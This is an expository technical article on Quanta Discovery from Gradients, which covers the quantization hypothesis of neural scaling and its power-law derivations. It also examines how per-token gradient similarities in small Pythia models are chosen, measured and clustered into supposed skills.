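# Discovering language-model skills by clustering per-token gradients

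## Quanta, scaling laws and gradients

Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG) sorts a language model's predictions into groups, each of which should reflect one piece of knowledge or one skill in the model. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, alongside a theory of why language models improve as they grow. On that theory, a network's knowledge comes in discrete units called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. To search for quanta in a trained model, QDG takes thousands of tokens (words or word pieces), computes how the model's parameters would have to change to predict each one better, and groups the tokens whose changes point in similar directions.

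### Prediction, loss and gradients

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. One token to be predicted, together with the text before it, makes up a sample, and the token that actually comes next is the answer token. The loss on a sample is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer token:

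$$\ell = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the answer token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, when the model gives the answer token a probability of one half, about 10 bits when the probability is one in a thousand, and zero when the model is certain of the answer. The average loss over a large body of text is the cross-entropy loss, the usual single measure of how good a language model is. It can never reach zero on real text, because earlier text does not fully determine what people write next. The part that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is reducible.

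Training lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters. The gradient, written $\nabla_\theta \ell$, is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly and all the others stayed fixed. A training step moves the parameters a small distance in the direction opposite the gradient, and training repeats this many times. Ordinary training averages the gradient over a large batch of samples, since the aim is to improve on all of them. The gradient can also be computed for a single sample, which gives the per-token gradient that QDG uses as input.

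Another idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers there have found circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out a recognisable algorithm in particular kinds of context. A well-known circuit in language models performs induction. When a stretch of text has already occurred earlier in the context, the circuit raises the probability of the token that followed it the first time. Michaud and colleagues were encouraged by earlier work by Olsson and colleagues, which found that the components responsible, known as induction heads, appear across language models and form in a sudden transition during training.

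### A smooth average and sudden abilities

A language model's average loss falls roughly as $N^{-\alpha_N}$, where $N$ is its number of parameters. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in $N$ cuts the loss by the same fraction, and a plot of loss against size on logarithmic axes is a straight line. A similar law holds for $D$, the number of training samples. Michaud and colleagues measured an $\alpha_N$ of about 0.083 on Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI trained at several sizes on the same data. They used the six smallest of the seven models and left out the largest, which has 6.4 billion parameters and did not fit the line. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found an exponent of 0.076 for other models.

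On some individual tasks, performance barely changes over a wide range of model sizes and then improves sharply, which researchers call emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the well-known examples are artefacts of the scoring, because a test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

The 2023 theory is an attempt to explain both sudden improvements and smooth scaling laws. It assumes that a network improves only in jumps, but that the jumps are small, very numerous and happen at different scales. Their average then looks smooth, and it follows a power law if the sizes of the jumps have the right distribution.

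### The quantization hypothesis

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an "indivisible computational module" that gives a model some basic skill, such as retrieving a fact or implementing an algorithm. The name alludes to Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. It is unrelated to the more common use of "quantization" in machine learning, which means storing a network's numbers at low precision.

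Text prediction might break up in this way because different texts require different skills. To continue the string "2534 + 7261 =", a good predictor has to be able to add, since memorising every sum of large numbers would be too inefficient. To continue a conversation between two physicists, it needs to know some physics. The hypothesis has three parts.

- QH1: Many natural prediction problems decompose into an enumerable set of quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not learned it, and its performance depends on which ones it has.
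- QH2: Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which puts them in a natural order. Well-trained networks learn them in that order, and the effect of scale is to get further down the list.
- QH3: The frequencies with which the quanta are of use in prediction follow a power law.

QH1 assumes that everything a model learns is discrete. Michaud and colleagues said this was probably their riskiest assumption, and that it could turn out to be simpler to explain learning as smooth at every level.

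Under QH2, a bigger network gets further down the same list, so it still contains everything the smaller network learned. An inventory taken from a small model would then remain valid for a large one, though incomplete. But scaling may instead change what networks learn altogether, in which case a new inventory would be needed at each size.

The theory's account of the order of learning has also drawn objections. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) compares the theory with accounts in which dependencies between skills determine the order, and cites work on language models in which component tasks are learned before the composite tasks built from them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the hypothesis for treating skills as independent, additive contributions. Michaud and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023 that a hierarchy of dependencies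 might be more sensible than a list. The general picture would still hold if a few rare prerequisites were learned early, but the derivation below requires skills to be learned at least roughly in order of frequency.

A word's frequency in ordinary text is about inversely proportional to its rank in the frequency table, a pattern known as Zipf's law. QH3 extends this kind of pattern to skills, whose frequencies can't simply be counted.

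### From use frequencies to a power law

Number the quanta $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ from the most used to the least used. The use frequency $p_k$ is the fraction of samples on which quantum $k$ improves prediction, and by QH3

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha > 0$ controls how steeply the frequencies fall. The denominator, $\zeta(\alpha+1) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, is only there to make the frequencies add up to one.

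Now assume that each sample relies on a single quantum, and that learning a quantum lowers the loss on its samples from $b$ to $a$, with the same $a$ and $b$ for every quantum. By QH2 a network with $n$ quanta has exactly the first $n$, so its average loss is

$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k$$

Everything now depends on the tail, meaning the total frequency of the quanta that the network has yet to learn. For large $n$ an integral approximates the sum well:

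$$\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^{\infty} k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

As $n$ grows the tail shrinks to nothing and the loss approaches $L_\infty = a$. What remains above that floor is

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

which is a power law in the number of quanta, although every single quantum arrived all at once.

Reducible loss falls slowly at the measured exponent, $\alpha = 0.083$. Learning ten times as many quanta multiplies it by $10^{-0.083}$, or about 0.83, and halving it would take roughly 4,200 times as many. The decline is slow because the distribution of quanta has a long tail. The most common quantum is needed for about 8% of samples, and a network that has learned the first ten thousand quanta still lacks the one needed for about 44% of samples.

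The result assumes the same $a$ and $b$ for every quantum, but Michaud and colleagues also worked through two alternatives. In the first, a network that lacks quantum $k$ can do no better than guess from overall frequencies, so its loss on samples that need the quantum is $-\log p_k$, and learning the quantum reduces that loss to zero. Learning a rarer quantum therefore reduces the loss on its samples by more, and the formula gains an extra term proportional to $n^{-\alpha}\log n$. The curve is no longer an exact power law, but its slope on logarithmic axes approaches $-\alpha$ as $n$ grows. In the second, learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the right answer by a fixed factor, and the loss again follows an exact power law.

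### Parameters and data

Since nobody can read $n$ off a network, the theory needs a way to turn it into quantities that experimenters control. The simplest assumption for size is that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $C$. A network with $N$ parameters then has room for about $n \approx N/C$ quanta, and

$$L(N) - L_\infty \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

so the parameter exponent $\alpha_N$ is just $\alpha$.

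For data, suppose that a network learns a quantum only once its training set contains some threshold number $\tau$ of samples that use it. Among $D$ samples about $D p_k$ use quantum $k$. The last quantum to make it is therefore the one for which $D p_n = \tau$, and because $p_n \propto n^{-(\alpha+1)}$, this gives $n \propto (D/\tau)^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. Putting that into the loss formula yields

$$L(D) - L_\infty \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

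The data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent, because each further quantum is rarer than the last and takes more text to learn. At $\alpha = 0.083$ the data exponent is about 0.077, so learning ten times as many quanta requires ten times the parameters but twelve times the data.

That argument applies when the network passes over the training set repeatedly. When it sees each sample only once, more data also means more training steps, and the speed of learning may be the limiting factor. If the number of steps needed to learn quantum $k$ is proportional to $1/p_k$, the exponent for steps is again $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

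Measured exponents fit these relations only loosely. On the Pythia training runs, Michaud and colleagues found step exponents between 0.037 and 0.06, below the 0.077 that their parameter exponent implies. They also compared parameter and data exponents from a range of earlier studies and judged the results too messy to support or contradict the model. Newer fits have not settled whether the relations hold. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on a language model that combines two kinds of layer, includes scaling fits for three architectures under matched conditions. For a standard transformer, the dominant design for language models, the parameter exponent was 0.252 and the data exponent was 0.213, close to the 0.201 that the formula gives. For a purely recurrent network, the parameter exponent was 0.183 and the data exponent was 0.227, which contradicts the formula because $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$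 can never be larger than $\alpha$. But the uncertainties were wide enough that the exponents of the different architectures were statistically indistinguishable, so neither result is strong evidence for or against the formula.

In the theory, $\alpha$ describes the loss above the floor $L_\infty$. The formula fitted in *Olmo Hybrid* has a separate term for this floor, but Michaud and colleagues reported 0.083 for the whole mean loss. Including the floor makes any such curve look flatter, which could explain part of the gap between 0.083 and 0.252. The models and data also differ. The worked example above depends on which exponent is used. At $\alpha = 0.252$, a tenfold increase in quanta would leave 56% of the reducible loss instead of 83%.

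A further weakness of the 2023 version is that parameters and data limit $n$ independently. In practice larger networks also learn more from the same data, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledged. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested a later form of the theory that lets the two interact:

$$L - E = n^{-\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{n} = A\,N^{-1} + B\,U^{-1/(1+\alpha)}$$

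where $n$ is the number of quanta learned, up to a constant factor, $U$ is the number of distinct training tokens, $E$ is the irreducible loss, and $A$ and $B$ are fitted constants. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. The typical error of this formula was 0.0125, against 0.0265 for the standard Chinchilla law, which gives parameters and data a separate term each and has one more constant to adjust. The Chinchilla form implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one, and in these experiments it helped the large ones more. A softened version of the quanta formula did better still, at 0.0080.

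This is decent evidence for treating loss as dependent on one quantity that both model size and data can limit. It provides little evidence about whether that quantity is a count of discrete things, since a smooth theory with the same bottleneck could produce the same curve.

The theory also says that the exponent depends on the data, not the network. *Olmo Hybrid* extends the theory to architectures that cannot properly express some of the quanta and so need more parameters and examples to approximate them. In this extension, the exponents stay the same and only the constants in front of them change. *Olmo Hybrid* also cautions against reading too much into the precise values, which is sensible given the figures above.

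### Samples that need one quantum and samples that need several

The derivation assumed that each sample relies on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such samples monogenic, a term from genetics for traits that depend on one gene, such as cystic fibrosis. In a polygenic sample, several quanta affect the prediction. For instance, choosing the last word of a rhyming couplet might draw on grammar, the subject of the poem and the sound of an earlier line.

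As models grow, the loss on a monogenic sample should stay flat and then drop at the scale where the model learns the relevant quantum. On a polygenic sample, it should fall in several stages, or in so many that the curve looks gradual. Samples from multitask sparse parity, a synthetic task made of many separate subtasks, are monogenic by construction, while most tokens in natural text appear to be polygenic. Polygenic tokens fit poorly with QDG because it places each token in exactly one group.

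### Hutter's learning curves

Part of this theory was already in place two years earlier. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, set out to find the simplest model that could produce the power laws seen in practice. The learner in that model does nothing except memorise. The world consists of infinitely many features, where feature $i$ turns up with probability $\theta_i$ and always carries the same label. The learner stores every pair of feature and label that it meets, answers correctly when a feature comes up again, and fails when the feature is new. After $n$ examples (here $n$ counts examples, not quanta) the expected error is the probability that the next feature is one it has never met:

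$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \theta_i (1-\theta_i)^n$$

If the features follow a Zipf distribution, $\theta_i \propto i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, this sum falls off as $n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. The quantization model has the same data exponent, and it arises for the same reason.

Hutter's other cases show how much the predicted scaling depends on QH3. With a finite number of equally common features, the error decays exponentially. With infinitely many features whose frequencies fall off exponentially, it decays as $1/n$, a far steeper power law than anyone observes in large networks. The model produced exponents as small as the observed ones only with a heavy tail of rare features.

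Michaud and colleagues describe Hutter's model as arguably the closest prior work to their own. The main difference is the number of examples needed to learn something. In Hutter's model one example is enough, so whether the learner has picked up a given rare feature depends largely on luck, and the error in any single run is very noisy. In the quantization model, learning a quantum takes $\tau$ examples, with $\tau$ much larger than one. Chance then matters less, because a training set expected to contain a hundred examples of something will usually contain within ten or twenty of that number. Michaud and colleagues also covered scaling with model size, which Hutter had left aside, and applied the idea to real networks. Hutter had called the memorising learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, but maintained that it captured a true reason for the observed scaling laws.

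### Why anyone would want the list

If the hypothesis holds, Michaud and colleagues write, understanding a network "reduces to enumerating its quanta". A researcher would have a list of parts and a rough idea of how often each one matters, rather than millions or billions of parameters with no obvious divisions between them. Michaud and colleagues also imagined translating the quanta into something like computer code, which people could read and perhaps even run in place of the network. They suggested that someone who could estimate how often a skill would help with prediction in the training text could also forecast the scale at which models would acquire it.

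The theory describes how many quanta a network should have and how often they should be useful, but it does not identify any of them. Researchers have worked out some circuits in detail. However, use frequencies decline slowly, so a full list of quanta would be very long, and any practical method for finding them has to be automatic.

QDG relies on a guess that if a model uses the same internal module to predict two different tokens, that module's parameters should have similar, non-zero entries in both per-token gradients. The parameters of modules that play no part should have entries near zero. Tokens with similar gradients would then share a quantum. The method produces a set of examples for each supposed skill but does not explain how the network performs it, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* notes that the results often do not correspond to interpretable skills. Michaud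 and colleagues presented QDG as a preliminary first attempt to list quanta, and acknowledged that it was neither very principled nor scalable.

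## Choosing the model, the tokens and the parameters

Comparing the gradients of every pair of samples takes a lot of computation on large models, so Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. About 51 million of these are in the embedding, which converts input tokens into vectors, and the unembedding, which converts the final vectors into token scores. The other 19 million are in the layers that process the vectors in between.

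The samples came from the test portion of The Pile, the collection of web pages, computer code, scientific papers, legal documents and other text that EleutherAI used to train Pythia. Pythia did not see the test portion in training, which makes it harder for the model to succeed by memorising passages, although licences and other boilerplate appear in many documents. Michaud and colleagues also ran QDG on TinyStories-33M, a small model that other researchers had trained on short, simple stories.

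A model this small has mostly simple skills. Under QH2 these should persist in larger models, and *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which groups tokens in a different way, gives some support for this. The study used a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and computed a susceptibility for each of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Roughly, a head's susceptibility to a token measures how far the head's behaviour and the loss on that token vary together when the weights fluctuate around their trained values. The researchers grouped 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities, found 510 interpretable clusters, and examined the same clusters in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters remained coherent, judged by how many of the links between similar tokens ran within a cluster and how many led out of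 it. So tokens that are similar in a tiny model tend to stay similar in larger ones, at least by this measure, though the larger models could be using different mechanisms to predict them.

### Ten thousand confident predictions

Michaud and colleagues kept only samples on which the Pythia model's loss was below 0.1 nats. Since the loss is $-\log p$, the model had to give the answer token a probability above $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.90. For TinyStories-33M the limit was 1 bit, which corresponds to a probability of one half. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) applied variants of QDG to the same Pythia model with a limit of 0.1 or 0.3 nats, depending on the experiment. A loss of 0.3 nats corresponds to a probability of about 0.74.

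Michaud and colleagues used the threshold for two reasons. If a model has no mechanism for predicting a token correctly, QDG can't group that token by mechanism. They also suspected that samples with very low loss were more likely to be monogenic, and so better suited to QDG.

The first reason is sound, but it would justify a much looser limit. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.3 must also have some mechanism for finding it. The case for a limit as strict as 0.90 therefore depends on the intuition about monogenic samples. That intuition has some appeal, because if one quantum brings the loss close to zero, other quanta have little left to add, but several weak clues can also add up to near-certainty. Suppose the odds on a token start at 1 to 100, and three independent clues each multiply them by ten. The odds are then 10 to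 1, a probability of 0.91, so the sample passes even though the prediction needed all three clues.

Michaud and colleagues also treated a sudden drop in loss at one model size as an indicator of monogenic samples. This indicator doesn't work for tokens that the smallest model in their set already predicts, because they had no smaller model to show the loss before the drop. Loss curves over the course of training could be used for these tokens instead, since EleutherAI released 143 checkpoints of each model.

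The exact loss limit is also a matter of judgement, because Pythia's losses have no clear gap in which to place it. In multitask sparse parity, the network has either solved a subtask or not, so the losses form two separate groups and any limit between them selects the same samples.

A low loss has a further effect on the gradients themselves. Let $z_j$ be the score that the model gives to token $j$ before it converts scores into probabilities, and let $a$ be the answer token. Then

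$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{j \neq a} p_j \left(\nabla_\theta z_j - \nabla_\theta z_a\right)$$

The weights $p_j$ in this sum add up to $1 - p_a$, which is less than 0.1 for every sample that passes the Pythia threshold. Confident predictions therefore tend to have short gradients, and a perfect prediction would have a zero gradient, with no direction to compare. QDG rescales every gradient to the same length, but the direction still depends partly on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens, which can differ between two samples that rely on the same skill.

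The threshold also determines which skills QDG can find. Losses near zero are by far the most common in Pythia, so many tokens pass the threshold, but these tokens contribute little to the mean loss. Most of the mean loss comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, each of which adds more than thirty times as much as any token that passes the threshold.

Some of the missing skills are ones the model has only partly learned. If a quantum raises the probability of the right token from 0.001 to 0.25, it lowers the loss by about 8 bits, which is a large gain, but the probability is still far below 0.90. Other skills narrow the options without determining the exact token. A model may predict that a noun comes next, or that a character in a story is about to speak, while dozens of continuations remain plausible. No matter how well the model has learned such a skill, few of the tokens that depend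 on it will reach 0.90.

Errors also drop out, because a confident wrong prediction gives the correct token little probability and so has a high loss. QDG can detect a faulty rule of thumb only from cases where the rule happened to give the right answer. The clusters therefore describe what a small model already does well and don't cover its mistakes.

Michaud and colleagues used 10,000 samples in each of the two runs. In an interview, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud put the size of The Pile's test set at over 100 million tokens, so the Pythia run covered less than one token in ten thousand. This is a small sample for a list of skills with a long tail. If the 10,000 tokens were a random draw from the text, and quanta followed the theory's frequencies at $\alpha = 0.083$, only the 56 or so most common quanta would be expected to supply ten or more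 tokens each. From about the 475th onwards, the expected number would be less than one. The threshold changes these figures, because it removes tokens that need quanta the model lacks and so leaves a larger share of the sample for those it has. Even so, a rare skill could easily be absent from the sample or appear only once or twice.

### Filtering out induction

A model can solve many low-loss samples by induction. Michaud and colleagues removed a sample if its answer token completed a trigram, a run of three tokens, that had already occurred in the context. They worried that these samples were so common that they might interfere with the search for diverse quanta. They also reported that QDG "had trouble clustering such samples together" in early experiments.

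Their filter lets through cases in which only the one preceding token matches, which is the simplest form of induction. They conceded in a footnote that it was "not a very comprehensive filtering scheme". Marks and colleagues used a stricter rule, removing a sample if the last context token and the answer token had already occurred together as a bigram, or pair. This removes everything the trigram rule removes and more. It also removes many samples that don't need induction, because pairs such as "of the" recur in any long document and a model can often predict the second word without copying it. Either rule is more likely to remove a token late in a document than one near the start, because more text precedes it.

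Both rules depend only on the text, so the predictions they keep may still use the induction mechanism. Marks and colleagues found this mechanism in a cluster of samples that continue a numbered sequence. Some of the model's internal features responded to a pattern such as "A3 … A" and copied information from the 3, and another feature helped turn that information into a prediction of 4. The sample passes the bigram filter because "A4" has not yet appeared.

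QDG's trouble with induction is more serious than the leaks in the filter. Induction is among the best-understood mechanisms in language models, and it appears suddenly in training. That makes it as strong a candidate for a quantum as any skill, and a method for finding quanta should group its samples together. Michaud and colleagues gave no figures for the early experiments, so it is hard to judge how badly the method failed.

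A possible cause is the form that gradients take. Suppose that one layer of a network multiplies its input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for $W$ is then $\delta x^\top$, and the dot product between the gradients of two samples is

$$\langle \delta x^\top,\ \delta' x'^\top \rangle = (\delta \cdot \delta')\,(x \cdot x')$$

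Real gradients add up such terms over many positions in the text, but a single position is enough to show the difficulty. If one sample requires copying a surname and another requires copying a variable name in a program, their inputs may have little in common, and so may their error signals. The product is then close to zero even though the same attention heads did the copying. QDG's central guess, that samples using the same module have similar gradients, is plausible for a skill that always handles similar material but much less plausible for one that works on arbitrary content.

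Other measurements on single tokens have had more success with induction. Gordon and colleagues describe earlier work by Baker and colleagues, who used susceptibilities to link induction patterns in text to the induction circuit in a model with 3 million parameters and no MLP layers. Susceptibility gives one number per attention head instead of one per weight, which may make it less sensitive to which token the head is copying. But the model was tiny, so the result may not carry over to gradients in Pythia.

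### Which parameters to keep

In the Pythia experiments, Michaud and colleagues computed each gradient vector with respect to the weights of the attention and MLP layers. They left out the embedding and unembedding tables, partly because of their size and partly because their gradients might reflect a sample's input and output more than the computation in between.

The second concern is well founded. For a given sample, the embedding table has non-zero gradients only in the rows for tokens that occur in the context, so comparing these gradients would largely measure shared vocabulary. In the unembedding table, no row has a larger gradient than the row for the answer token, so comparing those gradients would tend to group samples with the same answer. Michaud and colleagues wanted to avoid both kinds of grouping. The same token can be the right answer for different reasons, and a prediction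 often depends on abstract patterns across the whole context instead of the last few words.

They also dropped the gradients of layer normalisation, the steps that keep activations within a standard range, because these gradients had seemed less informative about clusters in toy experiments. Layer normalisation has very few parameters, so leaving it out saves almost nothing. Marks and colleagues made the same selection when they clustered gradients.

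Some knowledge may be stored mostly in the excluded tables. A model can learn that one token usually follows another by adjusting the embedding of the first and the unembedding of the second, while the layers between them contribute little. QDG would then have only faint traces of that skill in the gradients it uses. Those gradients also still contain some information about input and output. In the formula above, $x$ carries information about the tokens in the context and $\delta$ about the answer token, so QDG can still cluster samples together because they share words.

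Michaud and colleagues used the gradients of all the network's parameters when they tried QDG on multitask sparse parity, so that experiment does not test whether attention and MLP weights are the right ones to keep in a language model.

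## Measuring gradient similarity and forming the clusters

After the choice of samples and parameters, QDG has 10,000 per-token gradients, each with about 19 million entries. Five steps turn them into clusters.

1. For each sample $i$, compute the gradient $g_i = \nabla_\theta \ell_i$ and join the entries from all the chosen layers into one long vector.
2. Divide the vector by its own length, so that every gradient has length one: $\hat g_i = g_i / \lVert g_i \rVert$.
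3. For every pair of samples, take the dot product $C_{ij} = \hat g_i \cdot \hat g_j$, which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.
4. Convert each cosine to an angular similarity, $\hat C_{ij} = 1 - \arccos(C_{ij})/\pi$.
5. Choose a number of clusters, $k$, and run spectral clustering on the matrix $\hat C$.

With 10,000 samples, step 3 compares about 50 million pairs. Step 4 converts the cosines to angular similarities because cosines can be negative and spectral clustering needs similarities that are zero or above. Angular similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.

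### How training on one sample affects another

The dot product of two gradients has a meaning that doesn't depend on any theory of quanta. Suppose that training takes one small step on sample $i$ alone, which moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To first order, the loss on sample $j$ changes by

$$\Delta \ell_j \approx -\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

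If the dot product is positive, training on sample $i$ also improves the prediction for sample $j$. If it is zero, training on $i$ has no effect on the prediction for $j$, and if it is negative, training on $i$ makes that prediction worse.

The cosine expresses the same effect as a proportion. Among steps of a given small length, a step directly against $g_j$ lowers $\ell_j$ the most, and a step against $g_i$ achieves a fraction $C_{ij}$ of that reduction. If the cosine is 0.6, the best step for one sample lowers the other sample's loss by 60% as much as that sample's own best step would. Without the normalisation in step 2, the samples with the longest gradients, usually those the model predicts less confidently, would dominate the comparison.

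*Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) used this quantity to study how neural networks generalise. One experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, arranged in groups of five related classes. Gradients aligned most strongly for two images of the same class, and less for images of different classes in the same group, though still noticeably more than for a typical pair of classes. The network had trained only on the 100 class labels, so its gradients carried some information about what the images had in common beyond the label. This is encouraging for QDG, although the label was still the strongest influence.

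Gradient dot products are also the subject of a large theoretical literature on the neural tangent kernel. For a network with a single output $f$, this kernel is the dot product $\nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$ for two inputs $x$ and $x'$. A language model has one output score per vocabulary token, so the kernel for a pair of samples is a matrix $K_{ij}$, whose entry for tokens $a$ and $b$ is $\nabla_\theta z_a(x_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta z_b(x_j)$. The chain rule then gives

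$$g_i \cdot g_j = r_i^\top K_{ij}\, r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the gradient of the loss on sample $i$ with respect to the scores. The kernel describes how changes to the scores on one input carry over to the other, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ pick out the changes that would lower the two losses. In the limit of infinitely wide layers the kernel stays fixed throughout training. In real networks it changes, so QDG's similarities apply only to the checkpoint that supplied the gradients.

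In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) proved a result close to QDG's central guess that similar gradients indicate similar computation. If a network has one output and uses each weight only once, then two inputs with identical output gradients also produce identical activations everywhere that the activations affect the output, so the network is doing the same thing on both inputs. The result doesn't hold for networks that reuse weights, as a language model does at every position in the text, because the gradient then contains only sums over the places where a weight acts. QDG also works with cosine similarities well below one, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't rule out a network using the same mechanism on two samples with different gradients, as seems to happen with induction.

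Training effects and mechanisms also differ more fundamentally. The gradient describes the parameter changes that would improve a prediction further, and when a token already has a probability above 0.90, those changes may have little to do with the mechanism that produced the prediction. Fort and colleagues saw something similar in networks that had begun to overfit, where gradients stopped aligning even within a class because further improvement required learning details specific to single examples. Pythia is not overfitted in that sense, but the remaining error on a very confident prediction could be just as specific to one example.

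The cosine also depends on how a network's designers chose to write its parameters. If they stored half of each weight in one layer and doubled it before use, the network would compute the same function, but the gradients for that layer would double and the layer would count four times as much in every dot product. Charpiat and colleagues point out that natural gradients, which account for how parameters affect the output, would remove this dependence, but QDG uses ordinary gradients. Its training-step interpretation also applies to plain gradient descent, while language models usually train with optimisers such as Adam that rescale the step for each parameter.

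### Similar inputs and similar errors

The dot product of two weight gradients, each from a single position in the text, is the similarity of the error signals $\delta$ times the similarity of the layer's inputs $x$, as in the discussion of induction. *AlphaToken* (2026) uses the same identity to estimate the value of individual tokens for further training.

A real sample has many positions, and its gradient adds up a term from each. The dot product for two samples with positions $s$ and $t$ is therefore

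$$\langle G, G' \rangle = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} (\delta_s \cdot \delta'_t)\,(x_s \cdot x'_t)$$

Each pair of positions contributes the product of its input similarity and its error similarity. Two contexts can share many words and still have a small dot product if those words don't influence the prediction, because the error signals at those positions are then close to zero. The dot product can also be small when the errors are similar but the inputs are unrelated. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), which estimates how much each training example contributes to a model, uses the formula to compute gradient dot products without forming the gradients themselves. It puts the input similarities in one matrix and the error similarities in another, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results.

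In the MLP of the last layer, only the final position can affect the prediction, so the double sum has a single term. In lower layers, attention carries information forward from earlier positions, and errors flow back along the same routes, so the gradients partly reflect how the model gathered its information. For example, if two predictions both rely on a number several lines back, both will have error signals at that number's position, and the corresponding term in the sum can be large even when the surrounding words differ.

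### Why samples with the same answer tend to cluster

Charpiat and colleagues used the gradient of the network's output rather than the gradient of the loss, because the latter also depends on the training criterion and the labels. QDG uses the gradient of the loss, so the answer token affects every comparison. The token's effect can be calculated exactly at the model's output.

Let $y$ be the answer token of a sample, $p$ the model's probabilities, and $e_y$ the vector with a 1 at position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is $r = p - e_y$. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) gives this formula and shows that the gradient for the unembedding table is the product of $r$ and the final hidden vector. QDG leaves that table out, but backpropagation computes all the gradients QDG uses from $r$.

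Write $\varepsilon = 1 - p_y$ for the total probability of the wrong tokens, and let $q$ be the distribution of that probability among them, so that $q_j = p_j/\varepsilon$ for every wrong token and $q_y = 0$. Then

$$r = \varepsilon\,(q - e_y)$$

The factor $\varepsilon$ affects only the length of the error, so it drops out of the cosine. Now take a second sample with answer $y'$ and wrong-token distribution $q'$. If the answers are the same, the cosine between the two errors is

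$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{1 + q \cdot q'}{\sqrt{(1+\lVert q\rVert^2)(1+\lVert q'\rVert^2)}} \;\ge\; \frac12$$

The numerator is at least 1, and the denominator is at most 2 because the squared length of a probability distribution cannot exceed 1. If the answers are different, the formula becomes

$$\cos(r, r') = \frac{q \cdot q' - q_{y'} - q'_{y}}{\sqrt{(1+\lVert q\rVert^2)(1+\lVert q'\rVert^2)}} \;\le\; \frac12$$

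since the two subtracted terms can only lower it and $q \cdot q'$ is at most $\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert q' \rVert$. Every pair with the same answer therefore has a cosine of at least 0.5, and every pair with different answers has one of at most 0.5.

The separation is usually much wider than these limits imply. For example, if each sample spreads its remaining probability evenly over ten wrong tokens, two samples with the same answer have a cosine of at least 0.91, even if they share no wrong tokens, while two samples with different answers have a cosine of at most 0.09. The derivation doesn't require low loss, so this effect would remain if QDG used a looser threshold.

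Output errors are least similar when the correct tokens compete with each other. If the answer to one sample is 4 and the model's only alternative is 5, while the answer to another is 5 and the only alternative is 4, the cosine between their errors is exactly −1, even though both samples could be exercises in counting. Michaud and colleagues did find a cluster of samples that continue numerical sequences with a variety of numbers, so the rest of the gradient can evidently add similarity that the output errors lack.

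The bounds hold only for errors in the scores. The first step of backpropagation multiplies $r$ by the unembedding table, which gives

$$\varepsilon \Big( \sum_j q_j u_j - u_y \Big)$$

where $u_j$ is the table's row for token $j$. Samples with the same answer still share the term $-u_y$. But the rows are not at right angles to each other, so samples with related answers may now have similar errors as well. Each layer further down changes the error in a way that depends on the sample's own activations, and the gradient then multiplies the error by the layer's input. By this stage the strict separation has become a tendency. It doesn't disappear, partly because each layer of the model adds its output to a running vector, and this lets some of the original error reach the lower layers without passing through the layers in between.

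Similarity between inputs may do little to offset this tendency. Marks and colleagues found that the vectors for 20 keywords in Pythia's second-to-last layer, from "nurse" to "dissertation", all had very high cosine similarities with one another until they subtracted the average vector. QDG does not subtract the average. If layer inputs are generally this similar, the input factor would be large for almost any pair of samples, and which gradients match would depend on the errors.

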